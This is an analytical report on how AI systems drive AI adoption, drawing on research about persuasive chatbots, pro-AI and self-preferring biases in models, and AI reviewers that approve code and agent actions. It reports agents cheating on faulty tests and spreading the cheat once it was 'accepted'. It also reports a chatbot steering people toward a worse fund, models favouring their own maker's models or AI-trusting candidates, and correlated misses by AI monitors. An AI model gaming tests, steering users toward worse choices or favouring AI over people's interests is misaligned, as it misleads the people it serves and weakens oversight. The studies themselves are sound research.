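For example, using invented fees, suppose fund A charges a £1 commission on each payment and 6 percent at the end, while fund B charges £4 and 2 percent. Before any growth, an investor who makes £50 payments keeps £46.06 of each in A and £45.08 in B, so A is better. If she makes £100 payments, B is better because she keeps £94.08 of each instead of £93.06. Choosing correctly takes a little arithmetic but no view about the stock market, and participants earned more if they chose well.

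The University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) reports on 3,700 participants who chose between two funds. Some got no advice, while others could consult a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had instructed to promote one fund or the other at random. Without advice, 64 percent chose the better fund. That share rose to 87 percent when the chatbot promoted the better fund and fell to 34 percent when it promoted the worse one.

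Disclosing a conflict of interest made no measurable difference to the chatbot's influence. In one version of the experiment, the researchers told participants that the chatbot belonged to a bank that could benefit from their choice. Another participant played the bank and earned a bonus if the investor chose the promoted fund. Greubel and colleagues also cite work by Salvi and others, in which persuasive chatbots led more people to choose sponsored products and disclosing the sponsorship didn't significantly reduce the effect.

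Human advisers were less effective than the bank's chatbot, though they earned a commission for success. The chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 10 percentage points more than they did when promoting the better fund, and lowered it by 14 points more when promoting the worse one. These advisers were ordinary participants, but the gap narrowed without closing in a smaller test with people who worked as financial advisers. Humans and chatbots used similar arguments and sent about the same number of messages, although the chatbot's tended to be longer. GPT-5 mini rated the chatbot's conversations as more persuasive, and these ratings statistically explained a good part of the chatbot's advantage, but a model may give higher ratings to text written in its own style.

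Financial knowledge gave only partial protection against misleading AI advice. People who chose to invest larger amounts generally knew more about finance. Over 87 percent of them picked the right fund unaided, but fewer than half did when given misleading advice. This is worrying for a firm like Marlow, whose finance director is good with numbers but has probably never bought an AI agent.

The experiment is also relevant to suppliers that use AI to sell AI. If a company that makes accounts-payable agents puts a sales chatbot on its website, buyers will know whose chatbot it is but may follow its advice anyway, much as with the bank's chatbot. Unlike the bank's, the supplier's chatbot also serves as a demonstration of the product when the conversation goes well. Marlow's director might reasonably be impressed, although the chatbot's skill at answering her objections is little evidence that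 the agent is good at matching invoices to deliveries.

A supplier's chatbot promotes AI because someone instructed it to, whereas the models in the pro-AI bias study had no such instruction. The savings experiment therefore measures how far people follow deliberate promotion. A chatbot with a slight bias but no instruction to promote anything would probably be less forceful and change fewer decisions, but users would have less reason to distrust it.

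### What executives did with ChatGPT

Managers aren't obviously better than other people at resisting AI advice. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the AI chipmaker Nvidia one month ahead. Some then consulted ChatGPT individually, while the others talked in small groups without it, and everyone forecast again. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average and became less accurate. Those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by about $2.20 and became more accurate.

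An experiment with one stock can't show whether this reflects pro-AI bias or simple extrapolation. Nvidia's fortunes depend on AI, but its share price had also risen steeply, and the version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no live market data, so it may just have extended the trend. The accuracy result also depends on what the shares happened to do that month. If they had risen sharply, the optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate. The change in the forecasts doesn't depend on the later share price, and it is good evidence that executives adjust their numbers after talking to a chatbot.

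People running a business have more time to sift the advice. The HBS AI Institute describes a field experiment that followed over 300 Kenyan entrepreneurs using AI in their daily work and found that its effects varied widely. The institute begins its explanation by distinguishing between receiving five ideas from an AI and picking a good one. An owner who already knows her customers well can discard the bad suggestions, and a finance director who has bought software before could do the same.

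### From one reader to a company's approval

A purchase like Marlow's agent might need the finance director, the IT manager and the chief executive to agree. Several approvers should catch more mistakes than one, but misleading advice can still do a lot of damage. In the savings experiment, 36 percent of participants chose the worse fund without advice, and 66 percent did with a misleading chatbot. For a rough calculation, suppose three managers each wrongly approve a bad AI purchase at those rates, independently of one another.

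| Who must approve | Chance of a bad purchase without advice | With misleading AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| One manager | 36% | 66% |
| Two of three managers | 30% | 73% |
| All three managers | 5% | 29% |

If all three managers must agree, a bad purchase is much less likely than with a single manager. But the advice then makes a bad purchase about six times as likely, compared with nearly twice as likely for a single manager. A majority vote gives no protection once each manager is more likely to be wrong than right.

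The managers' judgments probably wouldn't be independent, either. If all three read the same chatbot-written board paper, they may all make the same mistake, and the chance of a bad purchase could rise from 29 percent towards 66 percent. The Nvidia experiment suggests that discussion helps, but its discussion groups hadn't consulted ChatGPT. A firm would get closer to that result if at least one approver formed a view before seeing the AI's analysis.

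AI advice could also affect who the approvers are. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) took 566 real CVs and rewrote the personal statements to express different attitudes to AI, without changing the qualifications. Seven models compared the versions in pairs. They consistently marked down candidates who knew AI but stressed checking its work and keeping humans in charge. With GPT-4o, the version expressing trust in AI beat the sceptical version by 81 percentage points. Models didn't always prefer the trusting version to a neutral one, and differences in qualifications still counted in more realistic comparisons. But if Marlow used such a model to shortlist candidates for financial controller, the model might screen out the applicant most likely to question the agent's error rate.

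Mao and colleagues then simulated boards of directors with GPT-4o. They gave every board the same AI-written analysis of each proposal, and some proposals contained a fatal flaw, such as figures that didn't add up. Boards of AI-trusting characters approved 86.5 percent of the flawed proposals, sceptical boards approved 14.9 percent, and boards whose characters had no stated view of AI approved 51.4 percent. Since one model played every director, these numbers measure how GPT-4o behaves in a role. Human directors, who have budgets and reputations to lose, could behave quite differently.

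Budgets are probably a stronger check than the number of approvers. Marlow can't buy everything a chatbot recommends, so the agent has to compete for money with a new lathe and a roof repair. The managers who want those can also use a chatbot to write their proposals, which cancels out some of the persuasive advantage. But if chatbots kept steering managers towards AI projects, the advantage wouldn't cancel out, because the chief executive might then be choosing mostly among AI projects. AI's prominence in open-ended lists could matter most in a company at this stage, because it can influence which projects managers propose, and only proposed projects can be funded.

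Bad advice is also easier to catch over time. Participants in the savings experiment chose once, with no trial and no second opinion. Marlow would probably have a trial and a second opinion before it bought an agent. Like the salesmen who told Iowa's farmers about hybrid corn, a chatbot may have more influence on whether a product is considered than on whether it is approved.

Small purchases get few of these checks. A manager who can spend £50 a month without approval may ask a chatbot which tool to use, follow its answer and start using the tool the same afternoon. She is in a similar position to the participants in the savings experiment, so AI advice is likely to have its largest direct effect on small subscriptions and add-ons.

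## What happens when AI takes over the decision to adopt AI?

Where AI systems have taken over approvals, decisions come faster and AI agents do more of the work. So far these systems mostly approve software changes and individual agent actions, while people still decide whether to buy AI products. In routine cases, AI reviewers may catch more mistakes than people do. The main danger is that a reviewer built much like the agent it checks will miss the same mistakes.

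### The people who can say no

A large company's security, legal and purchasing departments can hold up an AI product for months, as Amodei's account of selling Claude Code showed. Line managers have less formal power, but they often decide how much a team uses a product after the company has bought it. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, a Melbourne Institute working paper, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) tested what changes managers' minds about AI. About 2,000 American and British managers each watched one of three two-minute videos. One summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, another summarised evidence that it displaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

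The displacement video lowered managers' intention to adopt or recommend AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two thirds of those who saw it scored below the neutral group's average. These managers also became less willing to hire, so they weren't simply choosing people over software. The productivity video had no average effect, probably because more than 70 percent of the managers already felt positive about AI, but it made those who knew little about AI more willing to recommend AI.

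The survey measured intentions a few minutes after participants watched a video, and a manager whose chief executive has ordered everyone to use AI may comply whatever she thinks of it. Still, the survey suggests a limit to persuasion. A chatbot can produce any number of arguments about productivity, but most managers already accept them.

Merritt and colleagues draw on the economists Aghion and Tirole, who argued that real authority often lies with the subordinates who control daily operations and information. In Pakistani football factories, for example, workers resisted a cost-saving technology by misinforming the owners about it. A clerk at Marlow could do the same by telling the finance director that the agent keeps failing on foundry invoices. If an AI system took over the clerk's checks, it would also gain much of her influence over what the director hears.

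### Approvals that AI already gives

Software companies have gone furthest in handing decisions to AI. At Meta, an engineer normally reviews each code change before it goes live. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer rose by 51 percent in a year, while the average length of changes submitted by people roughly doubled. It attributes more than 80 percent of the growth in volume to AI agents. Human reviewers fell behind, so Meta built RADAR, a system that can approve low-risk changes and put them into use without human involvement.

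A change written by an AI agent has to pass three checks. Fixed rules first exclude some kinds of code, including any that falls under American financial-reporting law. A statistical model then estimates how likely each remaining change is to cause a failure, and only the safer changes continue. Finally, a language model reads the code, and the change passes only if the model's confidence score is at least 8 out of 10. If the model finds a bug or a security flaw, the change goes to a person. Changes that pass go live after a delay, during which a person can still reject them.

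RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 into use. The changes it reviewed were reversed a third as often as other changes and caused a fiftieth as many serious failures. RADAR handles only the easier cases, so this comparison overstates its performance. A more informative result is that Meta saw no sign of more failures when it relaxed the risk limit for some changes from the safest 25 percent to the safest 50 percent.

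Meta's rules also let its coding agent take on more work if its record is good. The agent works from sets of standing instructions, each for one type of change, such as removing unused code. A set qualifies for automatic approval if its changes have caused no serious failures for 60 days and people have rejected or reversed few of them. Sets with a good record can get a looser risk limit and permission for up to 2,000 changes a day. People wrote these rules, and they are sensible, but the agent's share of the work can now grow without anyone deciding on each change.

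Other companies besides Meta have too much code to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They did so in the tenth month, by which time the load on each reviewer had also doubled. Within months of the order, automated review had overtaken human review in coverage. OpenAI has an AI reviewer check every code change proposed inside the company. OpenAI lets it miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that bothers them too often.

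Both Meta and the company in the mandate study seem to have gone through the same cycle. Agents write more code, human reviewers can't keep up, and the company brings in AI review, which lets agents write even more. Managers trying to clear a backlog can end up with AI overseeing AI without having debated whether they wanted it.

On GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, Amplifying found that 44 percent of the agent-written changes accepted into significant projects in May and early June 2026 had no human reviewer. For mid-July to mid-August, it found 55 percent. The samples contained only 230 and 268 changes, so the rise may not be a trend. The lack of a reviewer also doesn't mean that an AI approved the change, since the person who accepted it may have read it.

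AI now also approves what agents do while they work. Coding agents used to stop and ask the user before running a command that might do damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would make these decisions by default on several plans. Users had been approving 97 percent of the requests.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar option. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a restricted environment and needed no approval. A separate AI agent reviewed the other 720 and approved 713. After four of the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask a person. By April 2026, this option accounted for most use of the Codex desktop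 app inside OpenAI.

Outside software, the best-studied case is hiring, where employers use language models to screen CVs. Companies have published much less about AI that screens suppliers or approves purchases. A firm as small as Marlow would probably first encounter AI that approves purchases as a default setting in a product it already had.

### Choosing between a person and a machine

An AI gatekeeper with wider powers might have to decide whether a person or another AI system should do a job. The 2024 models that Bo, Mok and Anderson tested said they trusted human experts more than algorithms, but when they saw both sides' results they often bet on the algorithm even if it had done worse. Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and most of the problem had gone. Their regression results imply these rates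 of correct bets on a typical task:

| | When the human had the better record | When the algorithm had the better record |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger models, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller models, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger models, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

The newer models still did slightly better when the algorithm was the better bet, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Their stated trust had moved in the opposite direction from the 2024 results. All six rated the algorithm above the human more often than chance would predict, although the difference in average ratings was significant only for GPT-5.

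A current model that saw a month of results for Marlow's clerk and its agent would therefore probably pick the better one. The experiment made the choice easy by supplying ten predictions from each side and the right answers. But Marlow might not know which payments were wrong until suppliers complained, and the agent might have compiled the results itself.

The choice may also be between one company's AI and another's. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave long tasks to 11 models from seven makers and let each model pass parts of the work to any of the others. If a maker has *k* of the *N* models and one of them picks another model at random, the probability that it picks one from the same maker is (*k* − 1)/(*N* − 1). For a maker with three of the 11 models, that is 2/10, or 20 percent.

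When delegating work to other models, GPT-5.5 chose OpenAI's models 3.65 times as often as chance. The ratio was 1.85 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 1.48 for Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's models showed no preference for their own maker, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose Google's models less often than chance, with a ratio of 0.70. GPT-5.5's ratio came from only 52 delegations and DeepSeek's from 27, compared with 594 for Gemini 3 Flash, and the researchers ran each test once. A model may also have had good reason to choose its maker's products, but the models didn't choose very well in general. When they saw only names, they picked the best colleague for the skill in question 14 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for a random choice among ten. This rose to 30 percent when they could look up each model's record.

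If Marlow let its agent buy help from other AI services, a preference like GPT-5.5's would steer more of the firm's spending to one supplier. The finance director might never notice, because each purchase would be small and the agent would make it while doing other work.

### A shared taste for AI-written text

AI gatekeepers mostly judge people and products by reading about them, so it matters whose writing they favour. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) showed models two advertisements for the same product, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which product to recommend. In the version published in 2025, GPT-4 chose the product with the AI-written description 89 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for human judges, according to heise online's *AI systems prefer their own texts*.

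The gap was smaller for scientific papers. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 preferred the paper with a GPT-4 abstract 77 percent of the time. Human judges preferred it 60 percent of the time, which suggests that some of those abstracts were better. The human judges were a small group of research assistants, and all the models are now old.

Suppose Marlow's chief executive asks a model to rank next year's budget requests. The agent's proposal to take on expense claims might beat the warehouse manager's request for a forklift partly because of its style. The manager could remove that disadvantage by having a chatbot rewrite his request, but he would then be adopting AI because an AI ranks the requests. Laurito and colleagues warn that the cost of using a model could become a "tax" on taking part in the market.

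Marlow could reduce the bias by using a reviewer from a different company if each model favours its own writing, but not if they all favour AI writing in general. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 choices from the published study, in which the same five models were both writers and judges. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than the general pattern predicted (95 percent interval −0.8 to 4.6). All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77 percent of the time. On this evidence, changing supplier wouldn't help much.

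The evidence from hiring points the other way. Xu, Li and Jiang, in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied models screening CVs that other models had helped write. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes their finding that models preferred their own CVs to those by people or other models, with a self-preference bias of 68 to 88 percent. The effect may be stronger for some kinds of text than for others, so a firm would have to test its own gatekeeper model on its own documents.

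### Why a second AI reviewer may add little

A natural response to an unreliable reviewer is to add another. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each reviewer misses a bad change with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then

chance that both miss it = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the risk if reviewers make mistakes independently, and the second is the extra risk from shared mistakes. In the table, *p* is 10 percent.

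| Correlation | Both reviewers miss | Bad changes that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32 or 33 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

One reviewer alone would let through 100 of every 1,000 bad changes. An independent second reviewer would catch 90 of those 100, but a second reviewer whose misses had a correlation of 0.5 with the first's would catch only 45.

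A miss rate of 10 percent is realistic. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3 percent of test cases in which an agent went too far, for example by weakening a security setting. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between two such reviewers' misses. It is probably well above zero, because models are trained on much of the same text, tend to favour similar writing and, in the pro-AI bias study described earlier, all favoured AI. OpenAI's system does separate the agent that requests an action from the agent that approves it, as separation of duties requires, but both agents use the same company's models.

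A human second reviewer's mistakes would be more independent of the first reviewer's, but there may be many more of them. Anthropic paid 1,053 people to do coding work and replaced one of the permission requests they saw with an obviously dangerous command. Participants caught the command 13.6 percent of the time, whereas an automated check caught 89 percent of the same commands. People caught only six of the 116 commands the check missed, so using both would have cut the miss rate from 11.0 to 10.4 percent. The correlation between human and automated misses was only about 0.09, but the human reviewers added little because they missed so many of the commands.

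RADAR's design looks better on both counts. It combines fixed rules, a model trained on past failures and a language model that reads the code. These work in quite different ways, so they are less likely to miss the same bad change than two language models are.

### How one wrong approval can spread

The calculation treats each bad change as a separate event, but agents that work together can learn from what a gatekeeper lets through. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. They could honestly submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. They could also cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, though their instructions forbade this.

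When agents could see only honest work by their teammates, 4 percent cheated, compared with 94 percent when they could see that a teammate's cheat had been labelled "accepted". A reviewer that missed a tenth of cheats in both cases would let through about four cheats per 1,000 submissions in the first case and 94 in the second.

Rejecting a cheat did not always stop agents that saw it from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat, perhaps because the rejected code still showed them how to pass the test. Reversing a mistaken approval also helped only partly, cutting copying from 96 to 68 percent.

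These experiments involved one kind of programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In Vaid's experiment on warnings, a message from an honest agent reduced the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84.

Something similar could happen at Marlow if several agents shared a record of past approvals. One agent might split a £900 payment in two to stay under a £500 limit, and an automated check that looked only at the amounts would accept both halves. Other agents could then treat splitting as permitted.

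### The case for AI gatekeepers

AI gatekeepers greatly reduce waiting. At Meta, the median review time for a change was 35 percent lower with RADAR than with human reviewers. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

Automated checks are also more consistent than people. The people in Anthropic's test blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the automated check did as well late in a session as early on. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with human approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. Users had chosen which mode to work in and a model graded the harm, so this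 is weaker evidence than the experiment.

People can be unfair to machines as well. Bo and colleagues cite one study in which participants trusted algorithms less than human experts on 77 percent of tasks, and another in which people avoided betting on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed the human. A director who drops Marlow's agent after one embarrassing payment, but forgives a clerk who makes three, costs the firm money. The newer models in the betting experiment would probably have judged the agent and the clerk more fairly.

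Most of this evidence concerns small, repetitive approvals, which people review least carefully. The testers were also working in somebody else's test environment and had little to lose. When Claude presents a plan rather than a single command, users reject it 39 percent of the time, so they evidently do pay attention to larger questions. Deciding whether an agent should release payments is much more like approving a plan than approving one more command in a long series.

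AI gatekeepers can also be too generous. Before the main experiment in *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026), five models played a professor receiving emailed requests for a paper, a private dataset or a CV, and they approved every request.

Some human reluctance also reflects concerns that an AI gatekeeper might not consider. The managers who turned against AI after the displacement video did so partly because they saw fewer benefits and partly because they saw more risks, in about equal measure. Some may have been protecting their own positions, and others may have been thinking of their staff. An AI system that Marlow told to approve whatever saves money would have no job to protect, but it would also have no reason to consider what happens to the nine people in the finance office unless somebody told it to.

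## Who is driving adoption in today's deployments?

People drive most of today's adoption. AI agents have contributed too, mainly in software teams that already used them, but nobody has measured how much. Most organisations that use AI use it lightly, so the number of users is a poor guide to how much work has changed.

### How many firms use AI, and how deeply

AI adoption can mean that a firm has tried AI, uses it regularly, or has redesigned work around it. Official surveys come closest to measuring regular use. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. The share that had used it rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page of Census data from the consultant Kent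 Applied.

AI use is more common among large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged six successive surveys and found that 40.7 percent of American firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 33.5 percent of those of Marlow's size, with 100 to 249 employees. Results from before November 2025 aren't comparable, because until then the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. About 12 percent of the largest firms answered yes to that question in September 2025, and about 30 percent answered yes to the broader one by the following February. The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when an executive order made the Bureau ask about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI.

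In the European Union, 20 percent of enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024, according to Eurostat figures reported in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

Other sources give much higher numbers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9 percent of American businesses in data from Ramp, a spending platform, paid for an AI product in September 2026. In a McKinsey survey of May and June, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. But Ramp's data cover only its own customers, and over a third of McKinsey's respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. A firm like Marlow could also count as an adopter in both the Census and Ramp figures because one clerk used a paid chatbot to draft a letter.

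None of these figures counts agents separately. MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG asked 2,102 executives about agents in a 2025 survey for their report *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise*. BCG (2025) announced that 35 percent of companies were already exploring agents, which could mean a single trial, and another 44 percent planned to deploy them soon, but that few had worked out how to redesign their workflows. The report describes adoption as far ahead of strategy.

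In a newer survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, 80 percent had deployed agents, but only 2 percent gave them a high degree of autonomy. About 100 firms completed the survey, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of a Financial Times report.

Broader surveys show the same gap between having AI and relying on it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. In Britain, official statistics reported in TechRadar's *New data claims small businesses haven't expanded their use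 of AI* show that the average number of AI tools per adopting business rose only from 1.4 to 1.6 in the three years to 2026. The number of tools is a crude measure, though, since an agent connected to every system in the firm would count as one.

Software projects leave better records of adoption. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for signs that coding agents had been used up to February 2026. The signs were instruction files written for agents and commits (recorded changes to the code) that credited an agent. They found at least one of these in 28,418 projects, or 22.2 percent.

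Some projects that use agents leave no trace, because developers can stop an agent from signing its work. To allow for this, the researchers checked the projects with agent files and found that only 61 percent also had commits crediting an agent. If searching commits also finds only 61 percent of adopters without agent files, the 12,951 projects identified from commits alone imply a total of about 21,220 (12,951 / 0.61). Adding the 15,467 projects with file traces gives a high estimate of 28.7 percent.

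The study also measures the share of each project's commits that an agent helped with after the project adopted one. Its categories add up to about 8 percent of all projects where agents helped with at least 5 percent of commits, and about 3 percent where they helped with at least 20 percent. These shares are probably too low, because they leave out unsigned work and projects with few commits. They also predate most of 2026's new models.

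| Who | Wider measure | Deeper measure |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents to McKinsey's survey | Nearly 90% report regular AI use in some function | 37% credit AI with some increase in profit |
| Firms in four countries | 69% use AI | About 10% report an effect on jobs or productivity |
| British financial firms | 80% have deployed agents | 2% give them high autonomy |
| GitHub projects | 22–29% have used coding agents | About 3% have an agent's help with a fifth or more of commits |

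Nobody seems to have measured directly how many firms have redesigned their work around agents. The deeper measures are only proxies for this. For example, a bank could reorganise a whole department around agents while still requiring a person to approve each step.

### Overnight, in waves, or steadily

The GitHub study also shows how agents spread through individual organisations. At ioBroker, which makes open-source home-automation software, all 48 projects in the study adopted agents almost overnight. Pulumi, which makes tools for managing cloud computing, adopted them in waves. At Google and the Apache Software Foundation, adoption rose steadily.

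Robbes and colleagues don't say who made these decisions, but the patterns offer some clues. One person can add the same instruction file to 48 projects in an afternoon, so ioBroker's jump looks like a central decision. Separate groups of volunteers run Apache's many projects, so its steady rise looks like many small decisions. Waves of adoption might come from teams copying each other, or from a management programme that took a few teams at a time.

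An instruction file doesn't guarantee that anyone uses the agent. Among projects with visible agent files, 35 percent had no commits that credited an agent, and 22 percent had added their instructions once and never changed them. Some of the developers were probably using agents without crediting them in commits. Others may have ignored the agent.

New projects were much more likely than old ones to adopt agents. About 26 percent of the youngest tenth of projects had agent files, compared with 8 percent of the oldest tenth. Large projects were also more likely than small ones to have agent files, but agents did a smaller share of their work. A project with 70 contributors is likely to include some who use agents and some who don't.

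### Executives, employees and suppliers

The clearest example of an executive mandate is the order to double output with AI at the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied. Some engineers would surely have used AI without the order, but the company would have had less reason to push everyone toward the same goal.

That target was for output, which was at least related to what the company wanted. A usage target is easier to meet without doing anything useful. If Marlow's chief executive required every clerk to give the agent 20 tasks a week, a clerk who didn't trust it with invoices could ask it to reformat spreadsheets instead, and the firm's usage figures would still look excellent. Benaich warns that paying for a tool or generating more tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) proves only that there is activity.

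Employees also adopt AI before their employers do, or at least before their employers know about it. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports a survey in which about 41 percent of individuals were using generative AI for work in November 2025. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that around the same time 18 percent of American firms, accounting for 32 percent of employment, used AI in a business function. Even if every employee of those firms had used AI, at least 9 of the 41 percentage points, or more than a fifth of all users, would have to come from people who worked elsewhere.

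The two surveys may cover different kinds of workers, so the true figure could be smaller. It could also be much larger, because many people at firms that use AI don't use it themselves. Using a chatbot without the boss's knowledge doesn't necessarily break the rules, since many firms may have no rules about it. A similar habit shows up on GitHub, where the only sign of an agent in the files of 2,606 projects was an instruction to keep the agent's own files out of the shared project. One would expect this if a developer used an agent privately on a project that hadn't formally adopted it.

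Suppliers create demand in several ways, which now include sending deployment engineers to customers. In finance, they also provide much of the evidence that persuades a buyer the product is safe. Outside suppliers provided 53 percent of the AI systems that firms in the British survey considered most important. Only 24 percent of the firms had a deep understanding of these systems, and 81 percent relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about security.

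Microsoft is the best-documented supplier on GitHub, which it owns. Robbes and colleagues found that more projects had adopted Microsoft's Copilot than any other coding agent, and that Microsoft was the earliest and largest adopter among the organisations they studied. They suggest that the company wanted to set an example.

The timing of adoption also suggests that suppliers are driving it. The number of GitHub projects using agents began to rise faster in late February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, and faster still in mid-May, around the time several competitors released agents. Growth slowed in the autumn, then picked up in early 2026 after more capable models came out. The dates don't show whether marketing or product quality caused the growth, but they suggest that many developers were waiting for something worth using.

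### What the agents added

So far, firms haven't ended up using much more AI than they expected, which suggests that agents aren't spreading through them without anyone planning it. TechInformed, a trade news site, describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared businesses' expectations with what happened six months later. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026. In 2023, firms had expected AI use to grow much faster than it did.

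AI use may since have grown slightly more than businesses expected. In surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, 20 to 23 percent of businesses expected to be using AI six months later, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and by early October the share using it was 24.6 percent. That is still close to what businesses expected, but the survey measures only whether a business uses AI at all, so it would not detect an agent taking on more and more work at a firm that already used AI.

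The GitHub study documents two small ways in which coding agents help their own spread. First, they sometimes write the instruction files. A typical file describes how a project is organised, which commands to run and which conventions to follow, and the software loads it automatically the next time an agent starts work. Experienced developers had previously kept much of this information in their heads, so writing it down removes one of the obstacles that Patel and Narayanan describe. By November 2025, 19 agents could read the most common format, AGENTS.md, so an agent that writes such a file also makes it easier for the project to adopt a competitor's product.

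About a third of the adopting projects used more than one agent. This may be because the first agent makes the second easier to install, or because people who like one new tool often try several.

The second way is a kind of advertising. Many agents add a line to each commit naming the agent as co-author, which anyone reading the project's history can see. Rogers counted visible results among the things that make an innovation spread. The supplier chose the signature and the user can switch it off, so the signature isn't the agent's own initiative. Nobody seems to have tested whether developers who see these signatures are more likely to start using an agent.

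Meta's AI code reviewer is a stronger example. People decided to build it, but they would have had far less reason to if Meta's agents hadn't been producing so much code. This is self-driven adoption as a by-product, because the agents' output led the company to adopt a second AI system.

Overall growth rates can't show how common such cases are. If every business eventually uses AI, the rise in the Census figures between November 2025 and October 2026 corresponds to a speed *b* of about 0.5 a year in Griliches's formula for hybrid corn. At that speed, use would take about eight years to go from 12 to 88 percent. Electric motors' share of American factory power grew at a speed of only about 0.12 between 1909 and 1929. This comparison exaggerates AI's lead, because a firm can count as an adopter if it has a single chatbot user, whereas the figure for motors measured how much of the machinery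 they drove. Growth in this formula also depends on how many have already adopted, so the curve would look the same whether existing users persuaded their neighbours or existing agents connected and persuaded new users.

### Anthropic's use of Claude

Anthropic is the most favourable case for fast adoption. In its October 2026 securities filing, it reported that Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February.

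The second estimate is more interesting because leading work is closer to a redesigned workflow than writing code is. Shares of code also tend to overstate an agent's contribution. In the GitHub study, the median commit with an agent's help added 31 lines, compared with 11 for a person working alone. At those lengths, an agent that made half of the commits would write 74 percent of the new lines.

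Anthropic produced its 26 percent estimate with ratings from its own models, which is much like asking Marlow's agent to report on its own performance. Models also tended to overrate AI in the salary tests described earlier. But a constant bias wouldn't explain the growth. If the ratings were double Claude's true share in both months, the true share would still have risen about as steeply, from under half a percent to 13 percent. A change of raters or method between the two months would be a bigger problem.

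Some of this growth came from Claude getting better at the work, which doesn't count as self-driven adoption. But Claude also writes nearly all of Anthropic's code, presumably including many of the internal tools that connect later versions to the company's systems. Building those tools does count, and it may have saved a good deal of time. Anthropic would have had strong reasons to use Claude heavily anyway, so Claude's own work most likely sped up adoption that the company already wanted.

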